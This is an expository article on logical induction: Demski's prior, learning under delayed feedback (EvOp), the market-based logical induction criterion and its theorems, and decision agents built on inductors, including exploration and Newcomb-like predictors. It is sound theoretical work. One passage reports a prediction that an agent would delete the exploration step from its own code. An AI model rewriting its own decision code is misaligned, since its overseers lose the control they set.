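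The third condition also covers theorems. If every φₙ is a theorem, then exactly one of φₙ, "0 = 1" and "0 = 1" is true. The last two have probabilities approaching 0, so Mₙ(φₙ) approaches 1. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant, 2015) applied an earlier version of the definition to the sentences "no proof of up to n symbols shows that PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, each of these sentences can be proved in PA by checking the finitely many proofs involved, so the probabilities M assigns them approach 1. PA cannot prove its own consistency, and M's probability for that claim may stay below 1.

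The method that satisfies the definition builds sets of beliefs at random. It starts from the axioms and repeatedly draws a random program, with short programs more likely. It reads each program's output as a list of sentences, adds the whole list if it is consistent with everything accepted so far, and otherwise discards it. A sentence's probability is the chance that this process accepts it. No computer can check an infinite list for consistency, so at stage n the computable version draws 2ⁿ programs, runs each for 2ⁿ steps, and looks for contradictions only in proofs of length up to 2ⁿ.

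Suppose some program lists the theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. As n grows, the method becomes almost certain to draw that program. Any list that conflicts with the program's list contradicts a theorem, and a long enough check will find the contradiction. The method then accepts φₙ because it is on the list, without needing a proof of it.

Demski's original method drew single sentences. One sentence can claim that everything on a program's list is true, but the method may already have accepted the denial of that claim. *Why the Modified Demski Prior is better than the original* explains that the denial can be consistent with the axioms even when every item on the list is a theorem. Drawing the list itself, instead of a sentence about it, avoids this problem.

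The guarantee concerns the stage at which M recognises a pattern, not how long each stage takes to compute, and it does not cover the digits of π. Garrabrant and colleagues had no reason to expect their method to give a probability of 10% that a distant digit is 7. Probabilities of 91% for 7 and 1% for each other digit also add up to 1.

### Learning from frequencies when the answers come late

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) tre 

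ats the second task as a forecasting problem. A learner sees the results of small calculations and must predict the results of large ones. Larger calculations take longer to run, so the learner waits longer and longer to find out whether its predictions were right.

A standard approach is to average the predictions of a panel of forecasters, giving each a weight that shrinks exponentially with its total error. A reviewer for Open Philanthropy asked why the paper had not used this method. Soares replied that it fails when feedback is long delayed, and that the paper contains an example showing this.

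In the example, the learner predicts a fair coin once and then sees the result. It predicts a second coin ten times before seeing it, a third a hundred times, and so on. There are three forecasters. One always says 50%, which is the best possible prediction. The other two are gamblers, one always certain of heads and the other always certain of tails. The error is the square of the distance from the truth, so the 50% forecaster loses 1/4 each time, and a gambler loses either 0 or 1. If the first three coins land tails, the fourth heads and the fifth tails, the total errors are:

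| After coin | Predictions so far | Always 50% | Always heads | Always tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (tails) | 111 | 27.75 | 111 | 0 |
| 4 (heads) | 1,111 | 277.75 | 111 | 1,000 |
| 5 (tails) | 11,111 | 2,777.75 | 10,111 | 1,000 |

The latest coin accounts for about nine tenths of all predictions, so whichever gambler guessed it correctly takes the lead. If weights halve with each unit of error, the heads gambler has about 10^50 times the weight of the 50% forecaster after the fourth coin. The learner then predicts heads with near certainty all 10,000 times it is asked about the fifth coin, which lands tails.

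Giving later predictions less weight, so that each coin counts about equally, solves the problem in this example, but this fix fails if the learner has to predict the kth coin 10^(10^k) times. Garrabrant had found a similar failure in July 2015, in an approach modelled on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every program that might explain the data. The correct probability was 1/3, but programs that copied or reversed an earlier answer came to outweigh the programs that gave 1/3.

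EvOp, the algorithm in the 2016 paper, compares two forecasters only on predictions where they clearly disagree, and counts a new prediction only if the answer to the last counted one had already arrived. Each coin in the example therefore counts at most once. A gambler's average loss is 1/2 per coin and the 50% forecaster's is 1/4, so both gamblers fall steadily behind. EvOp scores each forecaster by its worst result against any rival, applies a small penalty to forecasters far down its list, and follows the one with the best score.

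If one of the forecasters gives the best possible probabilities on some part of the sequence, EvOp's predictions there converge to that forecaster's. This is a strong assumption, and the paper gives no guarantee for a forecaster that is merely good. Convergence may also be extremely slow, since EvOp uses almost none of the data when delays are long. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that calling their bounds on convergence time weak "is an understatement".

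They proved the theorem for random outcomes, but the digits of π are fixed. They expected it to carry over to fixed sequences that look random to every forecaster on the panel, but had no satisfactory definition of "looks random" for forecasters with limited computing power. The theorem also requires that all of the best forecaster's predictions eventually be checked, which excludes claims that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. *Benford Test with Gaps* considered frequencies in sequences that include such claims. Its author knew of no algorithm for that case, and proved that a similar but stronger requirement cannot be met.

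### The objection about running time

Open Philanthropy's reviewers thought both methods were far too slow. One wrote that enumerating all proofs takes exponential time, and that the search would "quickly explode before we see any reasonable probabilities". Another put the running time of the method in *Inductive Coherence* at double-exponential in n, and guessed that any other method with the same guarantee would be about as slow.

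By definition, the probability of a sentence at stage n is an average over every possible choice of 2ⁿ random strings of 2ⁿ bits each. Stage 5 already has about 10^308 such choices, so going through them all would take much longer than calculating the 10^100th digit of π. The delays paper also allows unlimited computation, and a reviewer called it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to answer a question about scarce computing power this way.

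Soares replied that "we're not looking for practical algorithms". He wanted a version of ideal Bayesian reasoning that could handle predictions about programs and mathematical conjectures. The existing ideals, such as Solomonoff induction, are uncomputable and still do not explain how to make such predictions. By that standard, he wrote, "doubly exponential" mainly means "computable", which he considered progress.

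This is a fair answer if the aim is a definition of good reasoning, and it protects the proof-based agents equally well.

### Why the two methods did not combine

Garrabrant had asked in August 2015 whether a single predictor could both respect logical relations and learn frequencies, and the two papers left that question open.

The method in *Inductive Coherence* accepts or rejects a list of claims as a whole, so one error eliminates a list even if most of its claims are true. For example, a program might list the claims "the 10th digit of π is not 7", "the 100th digit is not 7", "the 1,000th digit is not 7" and so on. If the digits are evenly spread, about nine in ten of these claims are true, which is the information a forecaster needs, but a single 7 eliminates the list.

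EvOp, by contrast, uses only track records. It predicts "this program outputs 1" and "this program does not output 1" separately, so unless it has an ideal forecaster for both, the two probabilities are not guaranteed to add up to 1. One could force them to, but the same problem would arise for every other logical relation, including those nobody has noticed yet.

Nobody had proved it impossible for one algorithm to do both. Later that year, *Logical Induction* derived both properties from a single requirement about betting.

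## How logical induction works

Logical induction treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market for bets on mathematical claims. It requires that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits at those prices while risking only a limited loss.

Logical induction adapts an old argument for the ordinary rules of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that someone whose degrees of belief break these rules will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. A test that requires avoiding every such loss is too strict for a reasoner with limited time. Only a logically omniscient reasoner would pass, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem that the reasoner doesn't can also guarantee a profit. Garrabrant and colleagues weakened the test in two ways. They considered only betting strategies that a program can compute quickly, and they let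 the reasoner lose some money to each strategy, as long as the total stays limited.

### The market

On each day of the market, a deductive process releases a finite batch of theorems, and it never withdraws one. For example, by day n it could have released every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n symbols.

On each day n, the reasoner also sets a price Pₙ(φ) for every sentence φ. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. The reasoner has to buy or sell shares at these prices, in whatever quantity the traders want.

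A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day. The strategy is a formula for how many shares to buy or sell, given all the prices up to and including that day's. An efficiently computable trader writes out its formula for day n in time polynomial in n. The orders must vary continuously with the prices. For example, a trader can reduce its order gradually from one share to none as the price rises from 49 cents to 50, but it can't buy a whole share at every price below 50 cents and none at 50 or above.

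Suppose a trader buys four shares in "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, and sells three shares in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and one share in Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. It pays $2.47 overall. Once the deductive process has settled that 1 + 1 = 2, the four shares are worth $4 and the trader owes nothing on the three it sold. It still owes $1 if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so it makes a profit whether the conjecture is true ($0.53) or false ($1.53).

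Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every outcome that is still open. They call each outcome a world, and a world labels every sentence true or false. A world is open on day n if it agrees with the theorems released by then and follows the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". Many impossible worlds remain open because the deductive process hasn't yet exposed the contradictions in them.

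Valuing holdings across worlds matters because some shares never pay out. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but can prove neither φ nor ψ. A trader spends $5 on ten shares in φ at 20 cents each and ten in ψ at 30 cents each. At first, both sentences are false in some open world, and there the trader has lost its $5. After the deductive process releases "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every open world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead.

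The criterion has two parts:

- A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds open on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit.
- A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that satisfies this criterion. Because of the lower limit, a trader that risks unlimited losses doesn't count as exploiting the market. For example, a trader could buy a share in the same undecidable sentence every day. The trader's worth would grow without limit in worlds where the sentence is true, but fall without limit in worlds where it is false.

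### A share that trades too high

Consider one claim each day of the form "this digit of π is 7". Each digit must be so distant that no trader has time to calculate it that day. Using the nth digit on day n would be too easy, because a program can calculate it in time polynomial in n. Suppose one in ten of the claims is true, but the market keeps pricing them at 15 cents.

A trader that sells one share in each claim receives 15 cents every time and pays out $1 one time in ten. It gains 5 cents per share on average, or about $50 over 1,000 claims.

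The trader must sell these shares one at a time, waiting until the deductive process has settled each digit before selling the next share. Until the digits are settled, there may be an open world in which every one of them is a 7. If the trader sold 1,000 shares without waiting, it would be down $850 in that world, and further sales would increase the loss without limit. The waits may be enormously long, but the criterion has no deadline.

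Because the trader has only one unsettled share at a time, it never risks more than 85 cents on unknown digits. A run of 7s may cost it money for a while. But if the proportion of 7s tends to one in ten, its net losses never exceed some fixed amount, and its profits eventually grow without limit. This trader exploits the market, so a logical inductor can't keep the price at 15 cents.

The same argument works for a price that keeps returning to 11 cents, or to 10.1, although the profit per share is smaller. If the price keeps falling below 10 cents by some fixed margin, a trader can profit by buying instead. The prices of successive days' claims must therefore approach 10 cents.

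The general theorem has three conditions. A program must be able to write out the nth sentence in time polynomial in n, the axioms must eventually settle every sentence, and the sentences must look random. Sentences look random if the proportion of true ones tends to the same number p in every infinite selection that an efficient program can make, even if the program uses the market's prices. Under these conditions, the price Pₙ(φₙ) approaches p. For the digits of π, the third condition is an assumption. If some efficient rule could pick out digits that are 7 more often than the rest, traders would use it and the prices would adjust to reflect the pattern.

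This definition of "looks random" is relative to the reasoner. The earlier work on delayed feedback had no such definition. A stronger version of the theorem covers that work's hardest case, in which the learner must predict the same coin toss many times before seeing the result. It applies only to selections that, like the patient seller, place limited weight on claims before their answers arrive.

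### The algorithm

Nothing so far shows that any market satisfies the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one does by constructing it. Their algorithm predicts what all the traders together will do and sets prices that leave them no profit:

1. **List the traders.** Go through every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, run the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If it doesn't produce a valid strategy in that time, it makes no trade. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere on this list.
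2. **Cap their losses.** Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Scale down a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget in some open world. A trader whose losses stay below b dollars is unaffected by a budget of b.
3. **Combine them.** Give the copy of the kth trader with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b), and add up all the weighted orders. The result is a single large trader, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the trading firm.
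4. **Set the prices.** Find prices at which the trading firm can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

The weights limit the firm's total losses to $2, because a copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars and the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b is 2. If any copy makes unlimited profits, the firm receives a fixed fraction of them, and the other copies can't lose enough to cancel them out. So if any efficient trader exploits the market, the firm exploits it too.

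The prices in step 4 depend on the firm's orders, which depend on the prices. A fixed point resolves this circularity. For example, if there is only one sentence and the firm orders 0.3 − p shares at a price of p dollars, it buys below 30 cents and sells above. The adjusted price is the current price plus the order, cut off at 0 and 1. At 50 cents the order is −0.2, so the adjusted price is 30 cents. At 30 cents the order is zero, so the price stays the same, which makes 30 cents the fixed point.

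With m sentences, the order for one share may depend on the prices of all the others. Each list of prices is a point in an m-dimensional cube. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous function from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. The price adjustment is continuous because the traders' orders are, so it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged.

At the fixed point, the firm places no order for any share priced strictly between $0 and $1, since an order would move the price. It may still buy shares at $1 or sell them at $0, but neither trade can make a profit, because a share is never worth more than $1 or less than $0.

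The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions. It stops at the first list that limits the firm's gain on day n to at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. These gains add up to less than $1 over all time, so the firm doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

A computer can carry out these steps because each day's work is finite. Only the first n traders take part on day n, and their formulas mention finitely many sentences. Above some level that the algorithm can calculate, a bigger budget makes no difference. Worlds matter only for the truth values they give to the sentences involved, so there are finitely many cases to check. The search for prices must end because Brouwer's theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist.

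The algorithm is also far too slow to be practical. With only 20 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10^40 possible price lists, and each may have to be checked against up to a million combinations of truth values. Whole cents may not be precise enough, because by day 20 the prices must limit the firm's gain to about a ten-thousandth of a cent. Garrabrant and colleagues give no figure for the running time, since it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the fractions.

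### Theorems about the prices

Most of the theorems are proved by assuming that the prices lack some good property, then describing an efficient trader who would exploit the flaw. All of the theorems assume that the axioms are consistent and that the deductive process eventually rules out exactly the worlds that contradict them.

The first result is that the price of every sentence converges to a limit, P∞(φ). If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 and back, a trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at each high, making at least 20 cents per swing without ever owning more than one share.

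The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning they obey the ordinary rules of probability. Suppose that φ and ψ can't both be true, and that their prices settle at 30 and 40 cents while "φ or ψ" settles at 80. A trader can sell "φ or ψ" for 80 cents and buy φ and ψ separately for a total of 70. Once the deductive process has shown that φ and ψ exclude each other, the payouts cancel in every open world. The trader keeps 10 cents each time and can repeat the trade forever.

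In the limit, theorems have a price of $1, refutable sentences have a price of $0, and sentences that the axioms leave undecided have a price strictly in between. If the price of an undecided sentence fell toward 0, a trader with $1 could buy one share when the price dropped below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents and so on, collecting more and more shares without ever spending more than its dollar. Because the axioms never refute the sentence, there would always be a world not yet ruled out in which every share is worth $1, so the trader's possible profit would grow without limit. PA leaves its own consistency undecided, so a logical inductor based on PA never becomes certain that PA is consistent.

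Demski's 2012 program already had a coherent limit. Logical inductors go further because many of their guarantees apply to the nth sentence on day n, long before the deductive process reaches it. Suppose that every φₙ is a theorem and that a program can write out φₙ in a time polynomial in n. Then

Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1,

however long the proofs are.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the gap between predicting a theorem and proving it with a version of Gödel's sentence. For any computable function f, let G(n) be the sentence "this sentence has no proof of f(n) or fewer symbols". If PA is consistent, it can prove G(n) by checking every possible proof of that length or shorter, but the shortest proof of G(n) has more than f(n) symbols. Even if f(n) is 10^(10^n), the price of G(n) on day n approaches $1 as n grows. They compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come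 to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

The method in *Inductive Coherence* had this property too, but it couldn't learn frequencies. A logical inductor has the property and can learn frequencies, and it respects a wider range of logical relations. If exactly three of seven sentences are true for every n, and a program can write out the sentences quickly, their prices on day n approach a total of $3, even when nobody can tell which three are true. If the total kept rising well above $3, a trader could profit by selling one share in each sentence and waiting. The same reasoning covers any fixed linear relation between the truth values.

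Yuan's 2016 post prompted a discussion of whether such an algorithm could detect analogies, which mathematicians often use to judge a conjecture. Benson-Tilsen replied that if two series of hard sentences are usually true or false together, the inductor learns to use one to predict the other. If a mathematician's intuition amounts to an efficient procedure, that procedure is already among the traders. The mathematician Mike Shulman found this philosophically interesting but doubted that many real analogies come as two matched lists of sentences.

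Logical induction guarantees only a weak form of calibration. The guarantee applies to any sequence of sentences that a program can write out quickly and that can each be proved or disproved from the axioms. Suppose the price of that day's sentence is between, say, 79 and 81 cents on infinitely many days. If the proportion of true sentences on those days tends to a limit, the limit lies between 79% and 81%. If the proportion never settles down, the theorem guarantees only that it keeps returning to that range, or arbitrarily close to it.

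The proportion may fail to settle even when the prices are sensible. In the earlier example of repeated predictions about the same coin, most of the predictions so far are always about the latest coin. The proportion of heads therefore keeps swinging, even though 50% is the right probability. A further theorem gives better calibration when an efficient program can work out each answer before the next prediction is due. The inductor's average error then tends to zero, with overestimates and underestimates cancelling out.

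### Why the liar sentence does no harm

A logical inductor is a program, so PA can express sentences about its prices, and the inductor must price those sentences too. This brings back the paradox of a sentence that refers to its own probability. Let Lₙ be the sentence "on day n, this sentence's price is below 50 cents".

If traders could react to the exact price of Lₙ, no price would be stable. They would buy at any price below 50 cents, because Lₙ would then be true, and sell at any other price, because it would be false. To prevent this, each trader's order must change continuously with the price. A trader might buy a whole share at 49 cents and sell a whole share at 51, but its order has to pass through zero in between, so the algorithm can find a price at which the orders balance. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of Lₙ on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows.

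The threshold can be any other fraction of a dollar. With "below 80 cents", the price approaches 80 cents and ends up so close that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side of the threshold it is on. To the traders, the sentence looks about 80% likely to be true.

The inductor's estimates of its own prices are approximately correct. For any interval, such as 40 to 60 cents, and any series of sentences that a program can write out quickly, the inductor assigns a probability to the claim that the price of the nth sentence on day n is inside the interval. As n grows, that probability gets close to 1 whenever the price is inside by some small margin, and close to 0 whenever it is outside by that margin. The margin can shrink towards zero as n grows, but there is no guarantee for prices right at the edge.

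The price of Lₙ is very close to the 50-cent threshold. The inductor can assign a probability near 1 to this price being between 49 and 51 cents and still be uncertain whether it is below 50. A logical inductor avoids the contradiction because its estimates of its current prices are never exact. On a later day, the deductive process can compute the old price exactly, and the price of Lₙ then moves to $0 or $1.

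### Trust in later beliefs

Agent A in the Löbian obstacle needed to know that whatever its successor proved would be true. A logical inductor trusts its own later prices in a weaker sense. One theorem is that today's price for a sentence approaches the price the inductor expects, on average, to set on a later day. If the inductor knew that it would soon raise a price from 30 cents to 70, it would raise the price now.

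A reasoner's expected later probability for a statement can equal its current one without giving it reason to trust its later beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives an example. A reasoner assigns φ a probability of 50%. It expects to become certain later that φ is false if φ is true, and certain that φ is true if φ is false. Its expected later probability is still 50%, although it expects to be completely wrong.

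They therefore prove a stronger theorem, which says roughly that

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p.

Suppose the inductor gives φ a low probability on day n. Its probability for φ, conditional on its later giving φ more than 95%, is still at least about 95%. As before, a program must be able to write out the sentences quickly, and the result holds only in the limit as n grows. The later day can be any day f(n) after day n that a program can calculate in time polynomial in f(n), even one as distant as day 10^n.

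The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition "P_later(φ) > p" with a gradual switch S. The switch is 0 if the later price is p or less, 1 if it is above p + δ for some small δ, and rises in a straight line in between. Write E for the inductor's expected value today, and count φ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then, with an error that shrinks to nothing,

E(φ × S) ≥ p × E(S).

If p is 0.95 and the inductor's expected value for S is 0.4, its expected value for φ × S must be at least about 0.38.

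A sharp condition would make the theorem false. Let φ be the sentence "my later price will be below 50 cents". If the inductor learns that the later price will be 50 cents or more, then φ is false and the inductor should give it a probability of 0, not 50%. The gradual switch reveals the later price only approximately, which isn't enough to determine whether φ is true. The inductor can therefore rely on its later probabilities in general and still assign a more accurate one now when it has exact information about a paradoxical case.

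Löb's theorem does not rule out this kind of trust, just as it does not rule out the probabilistic trust that Armstrong described. The inductor can assign 50% to both φ and "not φ" today while trusting its later opinion of each.

The inductor can also learn to trust proofs. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches $1 as n grows. Agent A had to repeat its successor's whole search to prove that the successor would never find a proof that a dangerous button was safe. A logical inductor can become almost certain of this without doing the search. It can likewise learn to trust a stronger theory such as ZFC, if that theory is consistent. If a program can quickly list inconsistent theories, the inductor learns to distrust them, even when the contradictions are very hard to find.

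This weakens the Löbian obstacle but doesn't remove it. The inductor is only almost certain, and no theorem gives a day by which it is certain enough for a dangerous decision. The self-trust theorem also covers only the same inductor on a later day, not a successor with a different design.

### What the criterion does not guarantee

The criterion places no requirement on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. One could set every price to 0 on each of the first 10^100 days, and all the theorems would still hold. A logical inductor's answer on any given day is therefore not guaranteed to be sensible.

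There is also no general way to calculate how long a theorem's price will take to settle near $1. Suppose a program could name, for every sentence φ and every margin, a day after which the price of φ would stay within that margin of $1 if φ were a theorem. One could then test any sentence by running two searches together, one for a proof and the other for a margin and a day after the named one on which the price was outside that margin. A theorem has a proof, and the price of any other sentence has a limit below $1, so exactly one of the searches would succeed. This would be a general method for deciding what PA can prove, and no such method exists.

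Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run but resembles useful methods that combine the predictions of many simple models. They suggest trying a simpler version of their algorithm on a narrow subject, with a small set of fast traders and an approximate search for stable prices. They left open the empirical question of whether this would learn logical patterns well.

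A logical inductor also can't choose to concentrate on problems related to a particular question, as a mathematician interested in Goldbach's conjecture can. David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, objected in the discussion of Yuan's post that this omits one of the most interesting questions, which is what gives a mathematician good reason to believe a particular conjecture. Yuan replied that how people use analogy is probably a matter for cognitive science, while the paper is about how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power should handle uncertainty.

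The most important gap for decision theory concerns what would follow if a false claim were true. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, a mathematician could say that if it were false, there would be elliptic curves of a certain unusual kind. After the proof, logic alone permits any answer, because a contradiction implies everything. A logical inductor may well have reasonable beliefs about such questions while the claim is still unsettled, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee it. An agent faces the same kind of question whenever it considers an action that it will not take. The logical induction criterion contains no rule for choosing an action, and it doesn't ensure that the inductor's beliefs about rejected actions are good enough to base a choice on.

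## Choosing actions with a logical inductor

The simplest way to build an agent on a logical inductor is to have it estimate the expected payoff of each action, conditional on taking that action, and choose the action with the highest estimate. The agent is a program, so "the agent takes the $10" is a mathematical claim, and the inductor assigns it a probability.

Suppose "the agent takes the $10 bill" costs 20 cents and "the agent takes the $10 bill and receives $10" costs 18 cents. The conditional price of receiving $10, given that the agent takes the bill, is 18/20 of a dollar, or 90 cents. A trader who thinks this is too low can buy one share of the second claim for 18 cents and pay for it by selling 0.9 of a share of the first. If the agent leaves the bill, both claims are false and the trader neither gains nor loses. If the agent takes it, the trader gains 10 cents if the $10 arrives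 and loses 90 cents if it doesn't. A bet like this, which is void unless its condition comes true, is called a conditional contract.

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, tried this rule on the five-and-ten problem. An inductor's guarantees hold only in the limit, so he used a series of agents, one for each day n:

```
A_n:
    if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10): return 5
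    else:                                        return 10
```

Here E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) is the expected payoff from taking the 5, calculated from the conditional prices on day n. The payoff U_n is A_n/10, so the 5 is worth 0.5 and the 10 is worth 1.

### How the agent can take the $5 forever

With some logical inductors, this agent takes the 5 every day. Garrabrant's example is an inductor much like the standard one, except that a single trader starts with most of the money. Each day, that trader bets heavily that the payoff will be 0.5 if the agent takes the 5, and 0 if it takes the 10. The other traders don't have enough money to move the prices back, so the agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the 5.

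The trader's bet about the 5 was accurate, and its bet about the 10 lapses because the agent didn't take the 10. The trader has lost nothing and can do the same the next day. This assumes that the deductive process works out each day's result by the following day. If the results take longer, the trader can still use this strategy on days spaced further apart.

PA easily proves that the agent gets 1 if it takes the 10, and the inductor's price for "the agent takes the 10 and gets 0" approaches zero. But its price for "the agent takes the 10" also approaches zero, and the conditional price of getting 0 given that the agent takes the 10 is the ratio of the two. If both prices are about a hundredth of a cent, each is almost exactly right, but their ratio is about 1 when it should be 0.

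A spurious proof has a similar effect. In both cases, the agent expects a poor result from an action, so it doesn't take the action and never sees the result that would correct its expectation. But the causes differ. Löb's theorem guarantees that any agent with the wrong kind of search finds the spurious proof, and the implication proved is true. The inductor's conditional price is untested, and if the inductor had divided the starting money differently, the agent might have taken the 10 from the beginning.

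It is unclear how much weight an example with such a convenient trader should carry. Sam Eisenstat, who worked on the same problems, said in the discussion of Garrabrant's post that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to consider the worst case. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real problems in very capable agents, but said the question was difficult.

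Eisenstat also described a fix, which requires that the inductor's prices always satisfy the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not", and that it give probability 1 to everything already proved. Once PA has proved that taking the 10 yields 1, the price of "the agent takes the 10 and gets 0" is exactly zero. The conditional price is then correct as long as the agent has any chance of taking the 10.

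This solves Garrabrant's example, but Eisenstat regarded the example as only an illustration. The inductor was meant for problems in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove what its actions lead to and must generalise from experience. Where such proofs are available, a proof-based agent that takes the action with the highest provable payoff already gets the $10.

### Exploration

Garrabrant's own suggestion was ε-exploration, which means taking every action with some small probability ε. The agent needs no dice for this, because it can use its predictions about itself:

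```
A_n:
    if P_n(A_n = 5)  < ε: return 5
    if P_n(A_n = 10) < ε: return 10
    otherwise choose by conditional prices, as before
```

Garrabrant (2020), in *What Would I Do?*, summed up the method as "try to predict what you would do, then do the opposite". If the price of "the agent takes the 10" stayed below ε, the agent would take the 10 every time, and traders would profit by buying. If the price stayed well above ε while the agent kept taking the 5, they would profit by selling. The price therefore settles so close to ε that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on, and the agent's exploration looks random to the inductor. The price of the liar sentence settles near 50 cents in the same way.

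Every so often the agent now takes the 10 and receives 1, and the rich trader has to pay out on its bet that the payoff would be 0. The trader could try to prevent this by holding the price of "the agent takes the 10" above ε, but it would then pay at least ε for a worthless share every time. Either way, it eventually runs out of money. The agent learns what the 10 is worth and takes the 5 only when it explores.

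The guarantee is only that the proportion of days on which the agent takes the 5 keeps returning to ε or less, or arbitrarily close to it. The proportion may not settle there, because exploration can come in long runs even if the inductor can't distinguish it from random.

One reader suggested instead giving some traders enough money to keep the market's probability for every action above ε, without making the agent take any of them. Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't bankrupt the rich trader. Its bets lapse whenever the agent doesn't take the 10, whatever probability the market gave that action. To bankrupt the trader, the agent must sometimes actually take the 10.

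Garrabrant compared exploration to the chicken rule, which also makes an agent take an action that it seems certain to avoid. But if PA is sound, an agent never has to act on the chicken rule, whereas an exploring agent does take bad actions. With ε at 1%, an agent explores about ten times on average in 1,000 decisions, and one of those could be a disaster. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) predicted that any agent with an exploration step would remove it from its own code to avoid this risk. A sensible agent would try an action only if it expected to learn something useful and didn't expect to fall into a trap it couldn't leave. The agents here can't make that judgment because each one cares only about its own day's payoff.

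One compromise is to explore less as time goes on, but a schedule that works is hard to find. If the agent explores with probability 1/2 on the first day, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, the probabilities add up to only 1, so a rich trader can discourage a good action forever at a limited cost. Probabilities of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have an infinite sum, so no trader can afford to interfere every day. But a trader that interferes only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on faces a total of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is again only 1, so the agent could keep making the same mistake on those days.

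*Density Zero Exploration* (2017) presents Garrabrant's solution. It assigns a positive weight p(X) to every set X of days that an efficient program can pick out, with the weights adding up to 1. On the kth day in X, the agent explores with probability at least p(X)/k. These probabilities add up to infinity over each set, so a trader can't safely target any of them, yet the overall rate of exploration still falls to zero. *A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* (2018) raised the worry that traders might learn too slowly whether the agent had explored, but its author later decided that prompt feedback on some of the days would be enough. The scheme also assumes that no action has lasting effects. An agent must never try an action that would destroy everything of value, and no exploration schedule allows for that.

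### When being predicted matters more than acting

Exploration also has a problem that no schedule can fix. An exploring agent learns what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly, which may differ from what happens when it takes the same action routinely.

Garrabrant showed this by changing the payoff to

U_n = (A_n + 100 × P_n(A_n = 5)) / 1000.

The agent still gets more for taking the 10, but it gets far more for being predicted to take the 5. This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is the agent's own inductor. With ε at 1%, and leaving out the division by 1,000, the payoffs are:

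| Price of "the agent takes the 5" | Agent takes the 5 | Agent takes the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 cents | 104 | 109 |
| 1 cent | 6 | 11 |

An agent that usually took the 5 would get 104 on most days. When it explored by taking the 10, it would get 109, because the inductor wouldn't have predicted the exploration and the price would still be 99 cents. The agent would learn that the 10 pays 5 more and start taking it. The price would then fall, and the agent would get 11. If it then explored by taking the 5, it would get only 6, which would confirm that the 10 pays more.

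Independent hardware faults had the same effect on the twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the payoff from defecting always seemed exactly 1 higher. Garrabrant describes a corresponding case for inductors, where an agent plays an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. If the agent starts by cooperating, the opponent doesn't predict its occasional random defections, so they get high payoffs and the agent learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to predict this and defects too, but the agent never connects the change with its own behaviour.

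A causal decision theorist would say the agent is right, since the price is already fixed when it acts. But the agent's behavior was a step backwards for researchers who had valued proof-based agents for taking account of copies and predictors.

MIRI's *Embedded Agency* gives an everyday example of the problem. Someone who occasionally explores applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer would reject a habitual thief but can't foresee a rare, experimental theft. Such a theft might be profitable, but the applicant wouldn't learn from it that a habit of stealing would have kept them from getting the job.

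Researchers had already developed a theory in late 2016 that needed no exploration and handled some predictors correctly. It is called asymptotic decision theory. The agent has a finite list of strategies and a finite list of models of its situation. Each model is a function that takes a strategy and returns a payoff. The agent goes through three steps:

1. It puts itself into each model and discards any model whose expected payoff differs from what it expects to receive in reality.
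2. In each remaining model, it finds the strategy with the highest expected payoff.
3. It picks the model that promises the most and follows the best strategy in that model.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, one model uses the same strategy for both the agent's choice and the predictor's forecast. Under that model, "always take one box" yields $1,000,000 and "always take both" yields $1,000, so the agent takes one box. By contrast, an agent that explores learns to take both. Because the theory chooses the model that predicts the highest payoff, acting on that model also tests its prediction. If the agent receives less than the model predicted, the model is less likely to pass the first step next time.

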